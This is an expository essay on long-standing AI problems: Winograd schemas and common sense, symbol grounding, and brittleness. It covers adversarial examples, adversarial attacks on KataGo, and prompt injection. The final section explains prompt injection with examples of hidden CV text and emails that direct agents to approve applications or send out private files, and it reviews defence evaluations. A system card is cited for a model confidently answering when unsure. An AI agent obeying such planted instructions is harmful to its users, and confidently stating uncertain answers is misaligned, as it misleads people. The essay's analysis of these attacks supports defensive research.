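In his 1995 article, Lenat cited the pen sentence as a case that word statistics could not resolve. He also cited a version of an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 book on language: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

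In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using sentence pairs called Winograd schemas to test whether machines can think. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the rules. The two sentences in each schema differ in one or two words, and the change reverses what a pronoun refers to. In the well-known example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

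The twin sentences block simple tricks. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it will score 50% when the examiner picks one at random. The same applies to any clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs in which the changed word gave the answer away by itself. In one sentence, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

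They thought what remained was "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could switch the answer for the sentence about the demonstrators. They could explain people's success only by supposing that people use what they know about the world.

For several years the scores seemed to bear them out. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best of them scored 58%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected later results on a standard set of 273 sentences:

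| Year | Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1 |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7 |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model | 70.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model given extra training on pronouns | 72.5 |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model given extra training on 40,000 similar problems | 90.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3 |

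In most studies, people got between 90% and 96% on problems of this kind.

A simple way to use a language model on the test is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn. The model assigns a probability to the sentence in which the trophy is too big and to the one in which the suitcase is too big, and the program picks the more probable sentence. Levesque and colleagues had expected that statistical techniques like this, applied to a large collection of text, would not work. They had in mind counts of which words occur together, but a large neural network can also represent how the probability of one word depends on the arrangement of all the others.

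One program built on the older, symbolic approach solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set of schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background knowledge. When an automatic parser processed the sentences, the program solved fewer than half. It could reason well enough from the right premises, but the older approach lacked a way to obtain them automatically, as Bar-Hillel had complained of the Advice Taker.

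### Passing without the ability

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the test's creators, that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would find a way to solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. He later wrote the history of the test with Davis, Leora Morgenstern and two others.

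Kocijan and colleagues concluded, as the critics had, that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not measure commonsense reasoning adequately. Its creators had assumed that a machine would need the knowledge people use to resolve a pronoun, but a machine might resolve it in some other way. The schemas also covered very little of common sense. Hardly any dealt with what one person believes about another's beliefs, for instance, or with needlework.

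Other researchers also found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easier than they looked, because they could be solved through simple associations, such as the one between roofs and repairs in a sentence about a fallen tree. Models that chose the right answer often failed to pick out the correct explanation for it. When Elazar and colleagues made the scoring stricter and changed how models were trained for the task, scores dropped significantly.

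This is a fair case against treating the 2019 scores as proof of common sense, but weaker evidence that the models had none. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the Elazar study covered only models with special training, and GPT-3 had scored 88.3% without any. They also thought large language models would probably solve schemas on subjects the test had missed. Their examples of nonsensical answers came from systems now several generations old.

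Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If more than 75% of the classifiers answered an item correctly, it probably contained a superficial clue, and the filter could discard it. One discarded pair of sentences relied on the association between advanced rock climbing and strength. The filtering left 12,282 items.

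The filter also damaged the design by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% of the remaining items as having no twin. Some items were badly written, including one that called the tables round and the tablecloths square, then asked which were square. Models initially scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people, but a later one reached 91.2%. WinoGrande was meant to make the challenge harder, but extra training on it had helped produce the 90.1% score on the original test.

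### Commonsense tests since then

General language models soon did well on tests like these without thousands of practice examples. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported scores of 87.5% on WinoGrande and 95.3% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a short description. The wrong answers in HellaSwag were ones that had fooled earlier models, and people score about 96% on it. Developers now seldom report either benchmark for their leading models, because scores so close to the human level reveal little about which model is better.

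SimpleBench, released in 2024, uses questions that look like puzzles but that people can answer by picturing the scene. In one, someone keeps adding ice cubes to a pan that is frying an egg, and the solver must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The question includes enough numbers for an algebra problem, but the answer is none, because the cubes melt. Nine people averaged about 84%. The best model at the benchmark's release scored about 42%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76% in November 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the gap may have closed.

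Early in 2026, a question closely resembling McCarthy's airport example spread online: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Several leading models recommended walking because the distance was so short. Those models could certainly have explained that a car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, but they applied a familiar rule about short distances and did not use that fact.

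### Was the knowledge in the text?

Commonsense facts affect what people write even when no one states them. Lenat had a good reason to think that a machine could not learn common sense by reading, since nobody publishes the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Readers would find it confusing or insulting. But characters in stories wake up before breakfast, and they stop eating if they fall asleep at the table. A model that predicts such passages well has to capture the pattern that people eat only while awake. On this view, the knowledge that Lenat's team spent 2,000 person-years writing down was already in ordinary text, and researchers lacked a method for extracting it.

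Kocijan and colleagues favoured a different reading, that the tests measured something narrower than common sense and that passing them showed little. They suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, on subjects no one selected in advance. This is much better evidence of broad knowledge than any pronoun test, and it supports the first reading. The narrower reading still explains why a model can pass a benchmark and then recommend walking to the car wash. A benchmark question, like Oka's city-guide test, usually lists the few facts that might matter, so the model does not have to find them.

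Getting commonsense knowledge into a machine is no longer a problem. Nobody finished the universal encyclopedia, which became unnecessary once models could learn from text. It is harder to judge whether the obstacle was deep. Lenat's method failed with roughly the resources he had asked for, which suggests that the problem needed a new idea. But statistical prediction of text was decades old when he started, and much of the later progress came from scale and better network designs. A researcher in 1984 might have recognised a language model as a far larger and cleverer version of something familiar, though almost nobody then expected common sense to come from predicting text.

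Using the knowledge reliably is a separate problem that, like the relevance problem, has returned in a new form. Language models sometimes fail to use a fact that they could state correctly if asked about it directly.

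## Symbol grounding: how words come to be about things

A language model can generate thousands of true sentences about horses without having encountered one. Its word "horse" might be about horses, or it might only be connected to other words such as "saddle" and "hay". Philosophers use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of explaining how a machine's words could be about things. People who judged the problem deep claimed that machines without contact with the world would fail at certain tasks and, separately, that words would mean nothing to such machines however well they performed.

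### The Chinese Room

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood the short stories they answered questions about. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment known as the Chinese Room, in which he does a program's work himself. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back the symbols the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

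He later restated the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms":

1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them contents.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

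The room supports the third premise, which critics usually attack. Many accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and still wouldn't know any Chinese. His critics replied that the man would then have two minds, and that the English-speaking one might not notice what the other understood. Other critics wanted to put the computer inside a robot with a camera. Searle thought the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, or, in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), "just more Chinese".

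According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show that digital computers could never understand language or think. But he assumed from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't predict what computers can do, and a machine's performance could neither refute nor confirm it.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

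In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a research problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which each unknown word is defined by other unknown words. This might just be possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts, but the decipherers could draw on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad then imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this was impossible, and that any program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

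*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words that define it. The network contains loops, so nobody can learn the whole dictionary from its definitions without already knowing some words. Harnad later put the minimum at around 1,000 words, from which definitions could supply all the rest.

His own proposal for learning those first words had two stages. The system would first form "iconic" representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its senses. These would let it tell two horses apart, but not recognise both as horses, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. It would also need "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything easily confused with them. The word "horse" would name that category. Once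 the system also had a category for stripes, it could learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw.

Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the categories. Many AI researchers expected to build a reasoning module out of symbols and attach cameras to it later. Harnad thought they badly underestimated the difficulty, and that there was "only one viable route from sense to symbols", which started with the senses.

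In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. He cited experiments in which artificial agents, some of them using steerable cameras, played guessing games about coloured samples or shapes on a whiteboard. One agent picked an object, found a category that set it apart from the others, and produced a word for it. A second agent guessed which object the word referred to. If it guessed wrong, the first agent indicated the right object and both adjusted their categories and words. After many games, a population of agents shared a vocabulary that nobody had programmed.

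The agents did connect words to things they could sense, which is roughly what Harnad had asked for. But the vocabularies were tiny, and the experimenters had designed the games. Someone persuaded by Searle would also say that the agents were still only running programs.

### The octopus test

With language models, the argument returned to systems without senses. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, taps the cable. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other.

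Bender and Koller granted that the octopus could pass for a person in small talk. They thought it would be found out when the conversation turned to unfamiliar situations in the real world, because it had never connected "rope" or "coconut" with anything. This argument, unlike Searle's, leads to predictions about behaviour, and their paper contains several:

- The islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for comments. The octopus could offer only vague praise. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults.
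- The islander is being chased by a bear, has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus could not help. GPT-2, the model Bender and Koller tried, produced nonsense. The writer Gwern Branwen put the same question to GPT-3 in 2020 and got some sensible replies, and current chatbots answer it easily.
- GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals". Bender and Koller argued that this would be beyond any model trained purely on text. OpenAI had already reported, a few weeks before they presented the paper, that GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80% of three-digit ones after seeing some examples in its prompt.
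- A model trained on Java code alone, with no examples of what any program outputs, could not work out the output of a new program. Language models now do this for many short programs, but they have also read manuals, tutorials and sample outputs, so nobody has run the test on the terms proposed.
- A model trained on text and on a separate pile of unlabelled photographs could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. This too is largely untested. In 2025 Dominik Schnaus and colleagues did manage to match some small sets of words with the right kinds of image using only the similarities within each set, and no labelled pairs. That is much less than answering a question about a photograph.

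The arithmetic prediction was plainly wrong, and so, in practice, were the ones about the bear and the catapult. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly say that the octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas GPT-3 was trained on a good deal of the internet, including advice about bears. That defends the story but not the general claim, which covered any model trained on text, however much text it was trained on. Like the creators of the Winograd schemas, Bender and Koller had a reasonable account of how people do a task and took it to be the only way to do it.

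They also predicted more generally that a text-trained system's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who means what they say. They didn't say when or how far, so any odd mistake by a language model could count as support.

### How much of the world is in the text

A model can learn geography as well as common sense from ordinary text. People mention Lyon alongside Marseille more often than alongside Osaka, which may lead the model to represent French cities as close together.

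In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested this on the Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained on text alone. They fed in the names of nearly 40,000 places worldwide and recorded the numbers inside the network. They then fitted a linear formula to convert those numbers into latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they hadn't used to fit it. With the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91% of the variation in location, but less than 40% for places within New York City, presumably because people write much less about where buildings are in relation to each other.

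A formula like this shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick had tested this in 2022 by drawing small grids out of text characters and showing GPT-3 some examples with labels such as "left" and "right". Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 then labelled directions correctly in new grids, even when Patel and Pavlick had rotated the whole layout. Rotation makes memorised answers useless because "north" no longer points to the top of the page. Smaller models could not label the directions correctly.

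The clearest test used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. About 0.01% of the moves it then predicted were illegal, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers also trained a second, much simpler network to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they repeated the procedure on an untrained network.

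The researchers then altered the network's internal activity to match a board with one disc changed. Its predictions shifted to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. If the network had contained information about the board but not used it, the predictions should have stayed the same. So the network had built something like a picture of the board and was using it to choose moves.

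Later work found limits to this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave trained networks a little extra training on a related task to see what they would extrapolate from. Othello networks retrained to write out the whole board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the right one. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions well but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation when retrained to predict forces. The networks had learned what their original task required, which was less than a full model of the game or the planets.

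Another 2025 study, by Wu and colleagues, looked directly for the link between words and scenes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes how the study used one set of tokens for things present in a scene and a separate set for words that people spoke. A matching scene made the corresponding spoken word easier for the model to predict, and the effect was larger than could be explained by how often the two occurred together. The researchers traced the effect to particular attention mechanisms in the middle layers, and predictions got worse when they disabled some of these.

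### The vector grounding problem

None of this settles whether the network's internal states are *about* Lyon or about Othello boards. A formula can relate almost any two sets of things if it is complicated enough, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a resemblance between a model's numbers and the world is not enough for reference. They renamed Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because a language model works with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older programs had symbols. They found that people had been using "grounding" for five different things. For the word "dog" these are:

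- referential grounding, which connects the word to actual dogs
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements
- relational grounding, which connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry"
- communicative grounding, in which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing by it
- epistemic grounding, which connects it to facts in a store of knowledge.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them comes to be about the world. The same objection applies to Harnad's solution, which still has to explain what makes an image of a horse about horses.

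The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for reference. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world through a chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets the first condition because fire causes it, but it doesn't meet the second, so it can't misrepresent fire. Some cells in the visual part of the brain meet both, because they respond to edges and evolution kept them for doing so. If one of these cells fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

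Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. People write about uranium because of what uranium does, so text carries information about it. Most people who can refer to uranium have also only read or heard about it. The selection comes from the training that follows text prediction, when human raters score a model's answers partly for factual accuracy. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone might be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game.

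Harnad disagreed in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepted that most words get their meaning indirectly, through other words, but argued that some must be grounded directly. A blind person can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have words grounded in touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model lacks.

The selection condition seems the weaker of the two. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that philosophers developed this theory for animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that a language model only borrows its connection to the world from its raters. Raters can also be wrong, in which case training selects for answers that seem true to them. The objection has less force against models also trained on results that a computer can check, such as whether code runs.

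### Solved, circumvented or inherited

Floridi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They say that language models circumvent the grounding problem by working on text whose authors had already grounded it. Their paper sets this out formally. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of statements that someone well informed could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model is reliable in that situation when

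P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that it adds nothing the sources do not support. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs and the model lists light, carbon dioxide and soil, soil falls outside the human set and counts as a hallucination.

In their diagram, an arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow. A person also has to interpret the model's output before it is about the world. The formalism is a tidy way to define errors, but it does not prove the philosophical conclusion, because the authors themselves left the arrow out. The argument depends on their reason for doing so, which is that only direct experience and taking responsibility for what one says can ground a word.

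*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language, without perception, memory or understanding. Rhee thinks it is a mistake to picture reference as a hook between one word and one object. People judge that someone is referring to Paris from what they can do with the word, such as accepting corrections, drawing inferences and telling the French capital from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. A model could inherit reference because people's dealings with Paris shape what they write, and training turns the resulting patterns into numbers that the model uses differently in different contexts.

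Rhee agrees with Floridi and colleagues that the model has never encountered Paris and that any connection it has to the city comes from people who have. They disagree about whether an inherited connection counts as grounding. It is hard to think of an experiment that would change either side's mind.

### What vision and robot bodies change

Many current models also take in images, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither ability is necessary or sufficient for reference. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match pictures with captions, but they think it fails their second condition for reference because nothing in its training rewarded it for being right about the world. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Connecting the language model to a robot did not change what its words referred to,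 because the model learned nothing from whether the robot succeeded.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about systems that learn from the results of their actions. Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room where looking at an unfamiliar object produced a sentence such as "This is a dax". The agent then had to pick up the dax to receive a reward. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add newer robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement.

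Harnad would accept that a robot might ground its words if it could recognise and handle things about as well as a person over a lifetime. Floridi and colleagues would not, at least for present kinds of robot, because these process sensor data and don't have experiences. Floridi and colleagues need to defend this requirement for experience more fully. The human brain also processes signals from the eyes, and their argument doesn't explain why those signals count as experience while a camera's count only as data.

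Developers have built the language part of a system first and attached the camera afterwards, which Harnad had thought would not work. His engineering claim has therefore held up less well than his philosophy. PaLM-E, a robot model that Google released in 2023, joined a language model trained only on text to a vision network trained only on images, and then trained the combination further. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a simple linear conversion between two such networks was often enough to produce accurate captions. Harnad was right, however, that neural networks would learn the visual categories.

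### One failed prediction and one open question

The practical prediction was that systems without contact with the world would fail at tasks that depend on knowing what words refer to. This was mostly wrong. Developers got past the obstacle without grounding their models in the way Harnad proposed, because the models learned much of the world's structure from text, as they did common sense. The predictions that nobody has properly tested concern training conditions that no developer has a reason to choose. One example is the prediction that a model could not learn what Java programs do from code alone.

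Whether a model's words mean anything to the model is still an open question, much as it was when Searle and Harnad wrote about it. In a survey, Millière and a colleague (2026) trace the disputes about language models to long-standing disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. The question counts as a deep obstacle because even perfect performance would not refute Searle's argument. For the same reason, it has not held up anyone trying to build a more capable system.

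## Brittleness: systems that fail just outside what they were built for

MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on bacterial infections, did about as well as specialists on the cases its builders had in mind. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that when someone entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. Nothing in the program covered treating the diarrhoea, so although the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before.

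McCarthy defined brittle programs as ones that are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that usually don't recognise their own limitations. In the 1980s "brittleness" referred to failures on unusual cases that nobody had chosen to cause a failure. Researchers now also use the word for failures on inputs that an opponent has picked, and these failures have proved much harder to prevent.

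### Missing knowledge or missing learning

MYCIN could handle only the bacteria, tests, antibiotics and other things its builders had given it symbols for. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and MYCIN responded to any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". That message at least warned the doctor, whereas the cholera advice looked just like good advice. MYCIN never went into routine use, and the specialists McCarthy asked disagreed about why. Some only wanted a way to keep it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

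Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, thought expert systems lacked general knowledge. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many narrow tasks, so a program could do its job well with almost no other knowledge, then fail completely on anything outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for example, might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People also get worse outside their own field, but more gradually. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, and after that on switching it off and on or hitting it. Lenat was already building Cyc to give programs this general knowledge.

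John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought brittle systems lacked the ability to learn. The world presents any system with "perpetual novelty", so a fixed set of rules will always meet situations it doesn't cover. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe his alternative, the classifier system. It holds a large pool of if-then rules, and those that match the current situation compete to act. When an action earns a reward, the rules behind it gain strength and pass some of the gain back to earlier rules that set up the success. The system also makes new rules by recombining parts of old ones. Holland hoped it would develop general rules for most situations and specific rules for the exceptions, without new rules disrupting what already worked.

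Lenat thought this order was wrong and that a program needed a large store of knowledge before it could learn much. Language models suggest that each side was partly right. Broad knowledge did make programs less brittle, but the programs learned it without a hand-written base. People used Holland's systems to play poker and control gas pipelines, but other ways of learning from reward have since become more popular.

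### Small changes that fool neural networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that learning did not remove brittleness. They took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and used the network's weights to calculate a tiny change to each one. People could hardly see any difference, but the network now classified a school bus as an ostrich. The altered pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different photographs.

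A year later, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues gave a simple explanation. Suppose a unit that adds up its weighted inputs has 10,000 of them, and its weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change then pushes the total in the same direction, and the total moves by

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

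If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The total would typically have moved by about √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, a hundred times less. That is why a network can cope with random speckle in a photograph and still fail on a chosen change that is no larger. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. Using a method based on it, they altered a picture that a network had labelled a panda with 58% confidence, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

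This explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why networks depend on such faint patterns. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested one answer in 2019. They altered each picture in a training set very slightly so that a network misclassified it, then relabelled it with the network's wrong answer. A person would see mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones. It got about 63% right, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

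The new network could have learned this only from the faint patterns, so the patterns must help predict a picture's contents. Training a network for accuracy rewards using them, even though people can't see them. On this account, better training of the same kind would not remove the fragility, because the training procedure is not at fault.

The most successful remedy has been to add adversarial examples to a network's training data. One standard test uses small pictures in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3%. An ordinary network classifies more than 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly and almost none of the altered ones. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified 74% of the altered pictures correctly. Based on how results had improved with scale, they predicted that scores would level off near 90%, but that getting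 far above 74% through scale alone was impractical. People also levelled off at about 90%, because some alterations changed what a picture seemed to show. Reaching even 74% took a decade of work, on tiny pictures and against a strictly limited attacker.

### Ordinary changes and broader training data

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford-based study of AI, called existing systems "quite brittle". It mentioned adversarial attacks and deep learning's trouble with data unlike its training data. Developers were already making progress on the second problem.

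Much of the evidence came from CLIP, the 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its developers at OpenAI compared it with an older network that had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test photographs, but not on other pictures of the same kinds of object:

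| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet (% correct) | CLIP (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |

CLIP differed from the older network in several ways, including its use of captions. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately and found that the diversity of the training pictures accounted for most of the improvement.

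A sceptic can say that CLIP had simply seen plenty of sketches in training. If so, broad training data widened the range of inputs it could handle but did not teach it to cope with inputs outside that range. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the limitation matters less to users if few of their requests fall outside the range.

The same has happened with language. Any leading language model would advise replacing a cholera patient's fluids. McCarthy thought programs would stay brittle until they could cope without anyone fixing in advance which facts were relevant. His example was marking answers to an exam question about how to find a building's height with a barometer. Students might propose dropping the barometer from the roof and timing its fall, or offering it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Nobody could list beforehand everything a marker needs to know,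 yet current language models can mark such answers sensibly. Odd failures remain, such as the advice to walk to the car wash, and rare road scenes still matter for driverless cars.

The other half of McCarthy's definition, about programs not recognising their limitations, has lasted better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a review of more than a million records of the model's training. The reviewers found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

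### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs are a good place to test whether success in the average case brings success in the worst case. They play far better than any person, each turn offers only a limited set of legal moves, and they train by playing against an opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

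The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo misjudged how vulnerable the ring was, and the attacker captured it. Skilled human players learned the trick and used it to beat several other leading programs.

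Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs and then trained fresh attackers against each repaired program:

| Repair | Win rate of a new attacker | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that contain the known trap | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and the defender | 90% | 26% |
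| The same nine rounds, with a different attacker | 81% | 5% |
| A transformer in place of the usual network design | 78% | not stated |

All these attackers used some version of the ring. The program repaired through practice never lost to the original attacker, but it did lose to a slightly different ring. Human players see the variations as much the same and find them no harder to stop. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

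The repairs made attacks harder, and letting KataGo search more before each move also helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against a repaired version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo did 16 times as much search. A later attacker still won 56% of its games against a newer version that searched just as much.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. If attacks took much less computation to find, a program could train against a far larger collection of them, and that might be enough to make it robust. The obstacle would then be an engineering one. But the researchers also thought that a robust Go program would probably need significant design changes.

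The experiment somewhat favoured the attacker, which trained against a copy of KataGo that could not learn between games. A person who lost twice to the same trick would start to watch for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is probing them, which would remove this advantage.

### Instructions hidden in text

Agents built on language models have a similar problem when they read emails, web pages and documents written by other people. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the text, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A job applicant might add invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve the application, or an attacker might send an email that instructs an agent to send out private files.

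The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is processing, such as an applicant's CV, as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C called models "inherently confusable" and thought prompt injection might never be fully preventable. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

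This argument from the system's design does not quite prove its conclusion. People also receive orders and quotations as the same kind of words, yet a proofreader does not obey a sentence in the letter being checked. Training can teach a model to make the same distinction. But unlike the separation in a database, which holds for every text, the learned distinction holds for the sorts of text used in training, and attackers look for text where it fails.

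Defences against prompt injection have often looked better than they were. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had similarly broken six of nine recent defences for image classifiers completely and another in part.

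Models themselves have become much harder to attack. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%. By July, in a different set of tests with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, attackers succeeded in only 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 and broke one scenario.

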